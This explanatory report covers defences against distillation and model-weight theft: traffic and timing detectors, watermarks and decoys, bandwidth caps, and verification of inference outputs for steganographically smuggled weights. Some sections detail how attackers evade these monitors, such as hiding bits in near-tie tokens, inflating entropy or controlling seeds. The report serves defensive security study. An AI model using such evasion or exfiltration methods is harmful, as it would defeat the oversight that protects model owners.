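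For the earlier weeks, monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of the campaigns. Pooling accounts clearly helps, but the pooled monitor detects groups with an unusual shared interest, so it could also flag a customer who tests a model on a standard set of maths questions.

The distillers were also unrealistically easy to find, because they made up 14% to 50% of each group. Fifty accounts among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%, and Khilar found no usable detector at 2.5% or below. When a campaign grew slowly enough to become part of the baseline, the revised version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of old baselines for comparison.

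Escaping every detector made the campaigns less useful for training. The most useful of them gave the student model 4.4 points on the maths test, compared with 10.4 for an undisguised campaign of the same size. This result comes from one tiny student model and one subject, and it doesn't apply to a company like Moonshot, which has an unlimited supply of real customers' questions to forward.

### Finding the rest of a campaign by its timing

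Group methods do much better when the provider already knows some of the accounts in a campaign. When given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's topic comparison recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign, but these tests used ideal thresholds and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

Timing can fill in the rest without any reference to content. A distiller's software usually has a fixed number of workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the full answer and then sends another, often from a different account. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, measures the resulting pattern with a ratio:

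R = variance of the number of busy accounts / sum of the variances of the individual accounts.

Suppose 40 accounts are each busy 20% of the time. Each has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which adds up to 6.4 across all 40. If the accounts belong to 40 unrelated people, the number busy at once averages eight and also has a variance of 6.4, so R, the ratio of that variance to the sum, is 1. If eight workers share the accounts and never pause, exactly eight accounts are busy at every moment, so the variance of the total is zero and R is zero. Real workers do pause, so real values of R fall between zero and one.

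Khilar gave the software 20% of a campaign's accounts and had it rank all the others. Using 20 minutes of data, it ranked a campaign account above an unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time for several common ways of distributing requests among accounts. The tests included between 1,611 and 3,069 real accounts from a commercial AI service. Searching the same service without any known campaign accounts worked much less well, and failed for one common type of pool. Some ways of assigning accounts also leave no timing pattern.

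A provider can also test a suspected link between accounts by secretly choosing some requests at random and finishing those answers slightly late. A worker that has to wait for a late answer also sends its next request late, even if it switches to another account. If requests on one account tend to come late after delayed answers on another, but not after on-time ones, the same worker is probably using both. Since the provider chose the delays at random, it can calculate exactly how often chance alone would produce the pattern.

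None of this shows why the accounts are connected. Khilar included a legitimate company that spread one queue of work over ten of its own accounts, and its traffic looked just like a copying campaign's.

### Advice from three US agencies

The September 2026 warning about six Chinese firms was *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The firms are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to the advisory, their campaigns have involved billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

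The CISA advisory recommends that providers look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. It suggests comparing usage with subscription type, and checking for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage and for traffic on the scale of a large business. The subscription check makes sense because the accused companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further indicators from the advisory, including round-the-clock use with no idle periods, coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts and sudden changes in identifying details. An honest customer running an overnight job could show any one of these signs, so they are more useful in combination.

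The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records. Distillers spread requests across several companies' services and switch automatically when one blocks them, so each company may see only a small part of the campaign.

Their remaining recommendation is to subtly alter answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful for training. This seems riskier, since a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require choosing suspects. The provider links the randomness in its answers to similar questions from different accounts. Each customer still gets answers with exactly the usual probabilities, but answers pooled from many accounts overlap more and are less useful for training a student model.

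Some of the advisory's details need checking. The agencies write that DeepSeek took data from Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September 2025.

### Accusations, replies and honest customers

The public case against the named companies rests largely on the providers' own accounts of their logs. In its February post, Anthropic described metadata that led to particular researchers but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the match. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

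Nobody in this dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that labs routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to covert copying without permission, but a traffic pattern can't show whether the copying was permitted.

Khilar's results give the best evidence that detection could harm innocent customers. Khilar simulated a check in which the provider slows down a suspected group at random times to see whether the work moves to other accounts. An honest team with backup accounts failed that check 82% to 98% of the time. *Inference-Layer Security (2026)* simulated a distillation account with about four sessions a day and a keen ordinary user with about five, so counting sessions would not separate them either. Khilar concludes that a person should review the alarms before the provider acts on them.

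The providers report much better results from their own systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier, limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, and charges for blocked queries. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it knows about, so the true reduction may be smaller.

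Much of the gain comes from protecting the model's written reasoning, which distillers value more than the final answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that in internal tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra's. The campaigns continue, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week.

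### Planting something in the copy

A provider that misses the campaign may still be able to recognise a model trained on the copied answers. Like a map-maker who adds a fictitious town to catch copiers, it can plant something in its answers and check whether it turns up in a competitor's model.

The mark has to be in answers that the distiller collects. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) points out that a student copies none of the teacher's weights, so it can inherit a mark only through the outputs it imitates. A secret response to a strange trigger phrase can identify copied weights, but it won't normally pass to a student that never saw the trigger.

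A planted false fact could pass to the student model, but it would mislead honest customers, and distillers check their data. The agencies mention sophisticated quality checks for this kind of countermeasure. Even *Watermark Basins* (2026) kept an answer for training only if it matched the known solution, which would remove a planted mathematical error.

A subtler possibility is a decoy tool definition, a made-up tool that a provider adds to the list a coding agent receives. If a distiller records these sessions and trains a student model on enough of them, the student might later try to call the nonexistent tool. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked in March 2026 and contained a setting called "fake tools". The leaked code runs on the customer's computer and includes a request to Anthropic's server, but it doesn't show how the server responded. It is therefore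 not evidence that Anthropic planted decoys in anyone's data or that a decoy ever surfaced in another model.

Most recent research uses statistical watermarks, which slightly favour certain tokens according to a secret key without changing an answer's meaning. *TextSeal (2026)* describes a test for whether a student model, trained on another model's answers, has inherited such a watermark. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter model write solutions to 5,000 maths problems and trained a 3-billion-parameter student on them. They then fed the solutions back to the student and recorded the token it rated most likely at each position. If the student has absorbed the watermark, these tokens should be ones the key favours more often than chance.

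A simplified, invented case shows why a faint trace can be enough. Suppose the key favours half of all tokens, and the student picks a favoured one 52% of the time. Over n independent positions, the excess in standard deviations is

z = (0.52 − 0.50) × √n / 0.5.

With 100 positions, z is 0.4, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, z is 4, and an unmarked model would score that high only about three times in 100,000. Neighbouring words in real text are not independent, so in practice the test needs more text or a correction for this dependence.

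*MarkTune (2025)* offers direct evidence that a watermark can survive distillation. A 7-billion-parameter student inherited a substantial part of its teacher's watermark after 5,000 training steps, with no loss of quality. But the conditions were favourable, because teacher and student had the same architecture and the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which is much more information than a distiller gets from ordinary text answers. The researchers did not test smaller students.

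*Watermark Basins* used the same two models as *TextSeal* but tested whether marking the answers made them worse. On two maths benchmarks, 100 student models trained on marked solutions did about as well on average as one trained on clean solutions. The share of marked solutions that passed the quality filter was within 8 percentage points of the share for clean ones. This is good for honest customers, and poor results would not alert a distiller to the mark. However, this kind of mark does nothing to discourage copying unless somebody later tests for it.

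A positive test would show that a model learned from the provider's outputs, but not how its developer got them. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company that did this would not need fraudulent accounts that a provider could cluster, but its model could still carry the mark. A developer who unknowingly collected marked answers from public web pages could also end up with a marked model.

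## Alarms on weight files and outbound traffic

A thief who steals a model's weights gets the model itself, not the imitation that distillation produces. To steal them, the thief has to find a file that may be a terabyte or larger, read it, and move it off the owner's machines. The owner can set alarms at each step.

### What an owner can log

Developers usually keep several copies of a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) considers five environments: training, research, internal use, the public service, and sites where another organisation runs the model. *Security*, a presentation on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still have weights on their own hardware and laptops.

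The simplest record shows which account opened the weights and when. On its own it makes a poor alarm, because the servers that answer customers read the weights every time they start. An alert needs a narrower condition, such as a read by an account that has never needed the file.

RAND recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a separate management system. A thief then needs both the file and a key, and the owner can log every key request. RAND also recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy in advance. Staff can then search the network for copies that nobody approved.

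Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar rule for access. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically. Any access without a matching permission is suspicious, even if it looks ordinary.

An intruder with enough control could erase the evidence. RAND therefore recommends logs that nobody can edit and, for stronger security, hardware that lets log data flow in only one direction.

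### A decoy model file

NVIDIA describes a canary model file that sends a beacon when somebody loads it. A security engineer first gets a unique hostname from Thinkst's service and attaches a note of where the file will be. A script then adds a few instructions to a model file, and the engineer puts the file in private storage under a tempting name, such as "super_secret_model".

If an intruder downloads and loads the file, the added instructions look up the hostname's numerical address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. That query reaches Thinkst's server, which sends the alert and the engineer's note. The model otherwise works normally, so the intruder has little reason to notice.

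This kind of beacon depends on the file format. NVIDIA used pickle, a Python format in which a file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call functions, so loading a pickle file can run any code its maker chose. NVIDIA prefers a safer format called safetensors, which contains only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Loading a safetensors file runs no code from it, so the file cannot carry this kind of beacon.

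Even a pickle file sends nothing if the thief's machine has no network connection. The lack of an alert is therefore weak evidence that nobody took the file. An alert arrives only after the thief has a copy, so an alarm in the real model can't prevent the loss of the most valuable file. If the stolen file is a decoy, the loss is small and the defender learns that somebody has got into the storage.

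NVIDIA suggests that the same method could track the use of a real model. But the beacon would then also fire whenever the owner's servers load the file, and staff would have to separate those alerts from the ones caused by a thief. Production servers would also have to accept model files that can run code, so anyone who altered a file could take control of the servers that load it. A decoy avoids most of this risk because no production server should ever load it. However, if all the real models are in safetensors, a lone pickle file may look out of place.

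RAND describes placing a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to. This decoy works with any file format, and the server raises the alert as soon as somebody opens the file, before the thief loads it. RAND recommends such honeypots but notes that many experts consider them ineffective. Anthropic also uses honeypots, though it does not say in its report whether any contain fake weights.

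### How long a theft takes

Suppose an intruder avoids the decoys and starts sending the real weights out over the network. The minimum time is

T = S/r,

where S is the size of the file and r is the fastest rate at which data can leave unnoticed. A 1 TB file contains 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Unnoticed rate | Time to move 1 TB |
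|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

A thief may not need to send the whole file, or to send it by one route. If the thief needs only a fraction f of the weights, compresses them by a factor c, and uses n routes that each carry r unnoticed, the time becomes

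T = fS/(cnr).

RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits per weight, since models still perform decently at that precision. For a model stored at 16 bits per weight, c is then 4. RAND also warns that if a model is made up of partly separate "experts", a quarter of its weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. With c = 4, f = 1/4 and four routes, the 93 days shrink to about a day and a half.

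Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that stronger compression could reduce the time needed to steal a model's weights from months to days. However, they tested 16-fold compression on a small model and only projected the higher ratios. RAND advises assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their actual size.

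A shorter theft also gives the defender fewer chances to notice it. In Brown and colleagues' model, the defender has a fixed probability p of detecting the thief each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 2%, a 93-day theft succeeds about 15% of the time and a 1.5-day theft about 97%. The real difference may be smaller, because four routes give the defender four places to spot something unusual.

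*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that rate limits work only if they cover every outbound connection from every place where the weights are stored. Otherwise, a thief could send the weights out through a connection that has no limit.

Small allowances can also add up. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take 1 GB of output a month from a server holding the weights, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One researcher would need 83 years to take 1 TB, but somebody who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months if the effective size is a tenth of the actual one. Together, the accounts could take 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model, far above the total of less than 1% a year that RAND gives as an example for the same kind of server. To stay below 1%, an owner has to count the output of all the accounts together.

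### Capping outbound traffic

An alarm on outbound traffic can go off when volume rises suddenly, a connection lasts unusually long, or a model sends more output than a person could read. A cap on outbound traffic slows a theft even if nobody notices it, which gives the other alarms more time to detect it.

For its fourth security level, RAND suggests capping all outbound traffic at about 5% of the size of the weights per year, and recommends enforcing the cap in hardware, for example with low-capacity cables. For a 1 TB model, the cap is 50 GB a year, or about 13 kilobits per second. At that rate, sending out the full file would take 20 years, or two years if its effective size is a tenth of 1 TB.

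*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft written with input from security staff at several AI companies. It proposes a hardware cap on outbound traffic tight enough to prevent weight theft even if every attempt goes undetected. Larger transfers would have to leave on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The cap would also slow a thief who hides weights in ordinary answers, the problem that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses. But Thiergart and colleagues assume the weights are much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave.

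That assumption is hard to satisfy for a popular public service. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) cites a figure from OpenAI's Sam Altman of about 100 billion generated words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 GB, so a single site handling all of it would use up RAND's 50 GB annual allowance in two hours.

Greenblatt suggests compressing the answers. A weaker model outside the protected site would predict each answer, and the site would send only the information needed to correct the prediction. In a small experiment, this took less than 1 bit per token. At 1 bit per token, 100 billion words a day would come to about 17 GB, which would still use up the allowance in three days. Dividing the traffic among more sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap, would give a thief more ways to steal the weights.

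With larger models, it is easier to keep outbound traffic below the size of the weights. In Greenblatt's example, a model with 100 TB of weights writes a short book for every person on Earth. If the text could be compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up about 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. The experiment did not achieve that level of compression, and Greenblatt thought it unlikely without further measures.

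Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent all theft except by physical break-in, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He later wrote that a trend towards smaller models had made the idea somewhat less compelling. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

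Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Of its more than 100 controls, Anthropic described this one as the most specific to protecting weights. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to remove the weights before detection, which implies that they were not yet that low. It did not publish the rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it would take to steal Claude's weights.

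Introducing the limits had a more immediate benefit. Anthropic had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. It also described the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary. Karnofsky's 2026 account shows this work was continuing.

### Which attackers the alarms should catch

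RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Main logs, alarms and limits added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A record of which account accessed the weights and when |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Logs nobody can edit, and checks for stray copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automated alerts on unusual traffic, manual checks, honeypots, and restricted ways of using the weights |
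| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware caps on all outbound traffic, and an alert for any behaviour staff do not recognise |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for production use, and inspection of devices |

Meeting a level takes many other measures, such as guards and background checks, so an owner cannot reach level three just by adding a honeypot and traffic alarms. In 2024, RAND considered level five impossible with existing technology.

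RAND's security levels first address insiders at level three, because an employee with permission to use the weights may do nothing that an access log would flag. RAND recommends letting staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, or in an isolated room where they cannot bring in or remove storage devices. Colleagues can also raise the alarm. According to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases in which employees were convicted of taking data.

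Bandwidth limits don't stop somebody from carrying a drive out of the building. Greenblatt points out that an intruder could also run the model on the owner's machines without moving the weights. The limits also don't protect the knowledge of how to build a model, some of which can leak in a brief conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

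In the standard it adopted for Opus 4, Anthropic promises a high level of protection against most attempts to steal the weights, including those by criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and "basic" insiders. The standard excludes state operations that specifically target Anthropic, as well as "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It therefore does not cover the employees best placed to steal a model, whereas RAND's third level covers insiders generally.

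In late 2025, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking this commitment, because it had promised protection against corporate espionage teams without excluding those of its own suppliers. Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The critic argued that an espionage team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's support, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. The critic put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%.

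Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applied the same protections, without exception, everywhere it deployed its models, including on cloud providers. Another employee argued that the standard did not cover the scenario, because people at a cloud provider with authorised access to the weights counted as insiders. The critic had understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The employee admitted not knowing why the definition referred to access to systems rather than to the weights, and promised to push for clearer wording.

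Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access had a long record of defeating such protections.

The critic has a point about the hardware. RAND noted in 2024 that the secure computing features of AI chips did not protect against physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote in 2026 that commercial chip makers still left such attacks out of their threat models. A cloud company's staff would also have to get past guards, cameras and colleagues to take Claude's weights, so the hardware gap alone doesn't establish that they could. Outsiders cannot judge how strong these barriers are, because Anthropic declined to discuss its arrangements with particular partners. If a partner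 controls the building, the network and the access logs, Anthropic may have to rely on that partner for evidence of theft by the partner's own staff.

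## Checking model outputs for smuggled weights

An owner can tightly cap most connections out of a data centre, but a public service has to send its answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Roy Rinberg and colleagues, considers an intruder who has taken control of the server that generates those answers. The intruder could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies for an accomplice with a customer account to collect. This is steganography, the technique Raz and colleagues used to mark documents.

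The simplest defence searches replies for long runs of digits and other odd patterns. A slightly better one uses a language model to measure how predictable the text is. Both catch crude attempts, such as a reply full of random characters, but they miss a message hidden in the choice between equally natural words. If the model could have written either "big" or "large", both look normal to a filter, and the choice can carry one bit. To detect that, the defender has to know which word the model should have written in that reply.

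### Tokens and seeds

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each position it scores every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, so the same question can get different answers. The draws use a series of random-looking numbers that a program generates from a starting number, called the seed. The same seed always gives the same series, so anyone who has the prompt, the weights and the seed can work out which token the server should have sent at each position.

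In Rinberg and colleagues' check, a gateway between the server and its customers logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate verification server, with its own trusted copy of the model, picks logged replies at random and repeats the calculation. Security staff then investigate replies whose tokens do not fit the seed.

The verification server runs the logged prompt and reply through the model in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position in the text actually sent. It does not generate a new reply for comparison, because one different token would change everything after it. Processing all the positions together is also typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the text.

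The sample can be small. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 replies has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. These sample sizes do not depend on how many replies the service sends. The verifier must also recognise the replies with hidden data in its sample, which is harder.

### Why honest runs differ

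The two servers sometimes disagree even without a fault or tampering, because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

AI chips keep more digits, but a model does a huge number of additions. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests the server is processing together. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, can magnify the effect because a tiny difference may change which subnetworks handle the token.

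Most of these differences are too small to change which token is chosen. *DiFR*, a companion study (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), found that over 98% of tokens matched when both sides used the same seed. Where the tokens differed, there were typically only two or three candidates.

### The fixed-seed likelihood

The fixed-seed sampling likelihood (FSSL) of a token is the probability that an honest server would have chosen it with the recorded seed, allowing for rounding noise:

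FSSL(t | s) = Pr[Sample(p, s) = t].

Here t is the token, s is the seed, p is the list of token probabilities (which varies slightly from run to run), and Sample is the rule for drawing a token. The verifier flags t if FSSL(t | s) < τ. The provider chooses the threshold τ using honest traffic.

Suppose a model is continuing "The cat sat on the" and the possible next tokens are "mat" with probability 0.60, "sofa" with 0.30 and "roof" with 0.10. One common sampling method gives each token a section of the line from 0 to 1, so "mat" covers 0 to 0.60, "sofa" 0.60 to 0.90 and "roof" 0.90 to 1. The seed produces a number u, and the server sends the token whose section contains u. Rinberg and colleagues represent the rounding noise as a bell curve around u. The table uses a standard deviation of 0.01 for this curve and a threshold of 0.01.

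| u | FSSL of "mat" | FSSL of "sofa" | FSSL of "roof" | Tokens that pass | Most bits hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.598 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 2 | 1 |

When u is 0.250, the verifier flags "sofa" even though the sentence reads well. When u is 0.598, it is so close to a boundary that rounding could have produced either "mat" or "sofa", so a thief can choose between them unnoticed.

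In general, if Aᵢ tokens pass at position i, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ Aᵢ bits. The most a thief can hide in a whole reply without a flag is

Σᵢ log₂ Aᵢ.

If 98 positions out of 100 allow one token and the other two allow two, the limit is 2 bits per 100 tokens.

The paper also proves a limit on how much data a whole reply can smuggle out. If the verifier accepts only replies with a probability of at least 2⁻ᵇ under the recorded seed, at most 2ᵇ replies can qualify, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Choosing one of 2ᵇ replies conveys at most b bits. This limit holds for any hiding method, even if the accomplice knows the seed. The theorem also gives a formula for the false alarm rate, but the result is above 100% at any practical threshold, so that rate has to be measured.

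The limit is lower if the accomplice cannot learn the seed and the server has little time to search for convenient replies. With two possible tokens at 2% of positions, it falls to just over 0.02 bits per token. Another theorem, for still stricter conditions, should give an even lower limit. But its printed formula gives 0.86 bits for the same values, so the formula probably contains a mistake.

### The result and its false-positive rate

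Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from real chats and replies of up to 500 tokens. Their serving software, vLLM, uses a different sampling method from the one in the example. It adds a random number, set by the seed, to each token's score and sends the token with the highest total. The verifier repeats this and measures the gap, d, between the highest total and that of the token sent. With noise of standard deviation σ, the token's score is

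log Φ(−d/(σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A perfect match has d = 0 and scores log 0.5.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model ranked the token before the random numbers were applied. A token that fails the likelihood test is "suspicious" if it was near the top of the ranking and "dangerous" otherwise. With a cutoff of eight, a suspicious token can carry at most about log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while a dangerous one can carry more because it could be any other token in the vocabulary.

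With both tests, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the channel on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which slows a theft more than 200-fold. If a service sends out 1 TB of text a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of 10⁻², or 1%, for this result, but its introduction gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. The lower figure is correct, since the graphs behind it show the rate in percent. The rate is per token, not per reply, and counts only honest tokens that the check labels dangerous. The check may also label up to 0.5% of tokens suspicious.

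If errors are independent, a 0.01% error rate per token gives an honest 500-token reply about a 5% chance of containing at least one token wrongly classified as dangerous. Checking a million such replies would therefore flag nearly 50,000. At the 0.5% limit, more than 90% of them would contain a suspicious token. The 0.01% is a rough estimate because it corresponds to only about 25 of the roughly 250,000 tokens in the test.

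### How far to trust the 200 days

The factor of 200 compares the checked channel with a server that can send any token. The paper puts that server's capacity at about 16 bits per token, which a thief could reach only by sending gibberish that a simple filter would catch. In the cat example, a thief who kept the words' natural frequencies could hide at most 1.3 bits. The check slows a careful thief by a factor of less than 200, because such a thief hides fewer bits per token even without the check.

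The time needed to smuggle out the weights depends on traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that a thief could still hide about 0.1 bits per token in outputs that pass the check. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to move 1 TB in under three days. This is a worst case in which the cluster is fully busy and the thief controls every reply. Compression would also shorten the time. With the tenfold compression RAND allows for, a theft that would otherwise take 200 days would take 20.

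Rinberg and colleagues warned that unusual prompts might let a thief hide more data in a model's outputs. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) confirmed this with prompts that doubled the amount of data leaked and cut the slowdown in theft to a factor of about 100.

Removing the rounding noise would help more than adjusting the threshold. Software that always adds numbers in the same order gives identical results on identical hardware. DeepSeek has published such software for a large production model, reportedly with little loss of speed. If both servers agree exactly, only one token can pass at each position, so the thief can't encode anything in the choice of tokens. The provider would still need the logs and the separate server, and a verifier with a different type of chip could get slightly different numbers.

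### Combining weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left each provider to decide how to combine token scores into an alert. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) first tried the obvious rule of raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. Over streams of 250 replies, this rule raised false alarms in at least 98% of honest streams and missed every stream from an attacker who did not know the seed. The false alarms occurred because rounding noise occasionally produced a mismatch on a low-ranked token. The attacker avoided detection by sending only tokens the model ranked highly, which the rule never classified as dangerous.

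Their alternative keeps a running score. It looks for replies containing a mismatch where the leading candidates were not close, since rounding is an unlikely explanation for those. From honest traffic, the researchers calculate q, an upper limit on how often honest replies contain one. The score starts at 1, and after each reply the software multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not. The software sets λ, which works like the size of a bet, before it sees the reply.

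Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A reply with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. On honest traffic, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. A theorem from 1939 then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. Four mismatched replies in a row would take it from 1 to 915. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "close". Allowing another 0.5% for errors in estimating q brings the limit on the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 1%.

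Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 streams per setting, made by resampling 250 replies. No honest stream set it off. The table shows how often it caught two kinds of attacker within 250 replies. Leak rates are in bits per token.

| Model | Leak rate without the seed | Caught | Highest leak rate tested with the seed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 100% | 0.036 | 100% |
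| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 100% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 100% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 100% | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor typically caught attackers without the seed after 6 to 14 replies. Attackers with the seed can limit themselves to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. The last two models in the table are mixtures of experts. About 1.7% of their honest tokens failed to match, compared with about 0.5% for the other two, which made the attacker harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that mixtures of experts are always worse, and the researchers recommend calibrating each deployment separately.

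A real theft of weights would take far more than 250 replies, but the extra time helps only if the leak raises mismatches above q. Small secrets are harder to protect. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 17 replies of 500 tokens. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights might need only the key, so the keys need their own protection.

### What the check takes for granted

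All these results assume that the intruder controls the inference server and little else.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The verification server is honest | An intruder who controls it can approve any reply |
| The logs are complete and tamper-evident | Data can leave in unlogged replies, or the log can show an innocent reply in place of the real one |
| Nobody can predict or influence which replies the verifier will sample | The thief hides data only in the others |
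| There are no side channels | The text can be perfect while the timing of the tokens carries the message |
| Attackers cannot influence the seeds | Every token can match its seed while the choice of seed carries the message |
| The verification server does not leak | The thief steals the verifier's copy of the weights instead |

The verification server is easier to defend than the server it checks. It can run slowly on simple code, and it only has to send out a verdict, so the owner can cap its outbound traffic very tightly. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having independent teams run several of these servers. They also suggest storing a cryptographic hash of every log record, with copies on other systems, so that an intruder would have to change many machines to alter one entry.

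The paper's main text allows outside attackers to choose the seeds, but an appendix requires that no attacker can. The appendix looks right, since a thief who picks the seeds barely needs to alter any tokens, and the paper's list of defences includes not letting customers set the seeds.

The monitor that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed also needs to be calibrated while the server is known to be clean. If an intruder is already leaking data then, the leak becomes part of the normal level.

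Neither study tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them. Some versions accept any token that is likely enough, which could give a thief more tokens to choose from when hiding weights in the output.

### Ordinary faults

Faulty software also makes a server send the wrong tokens. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and kept Claude from choosing the most likely tokens. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, or made obvious syntax errors in code. An open model can also behave differently depending on which outside company serves it. In an evaluation of providers of Moonshot's Kimi K2, some providers' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools.

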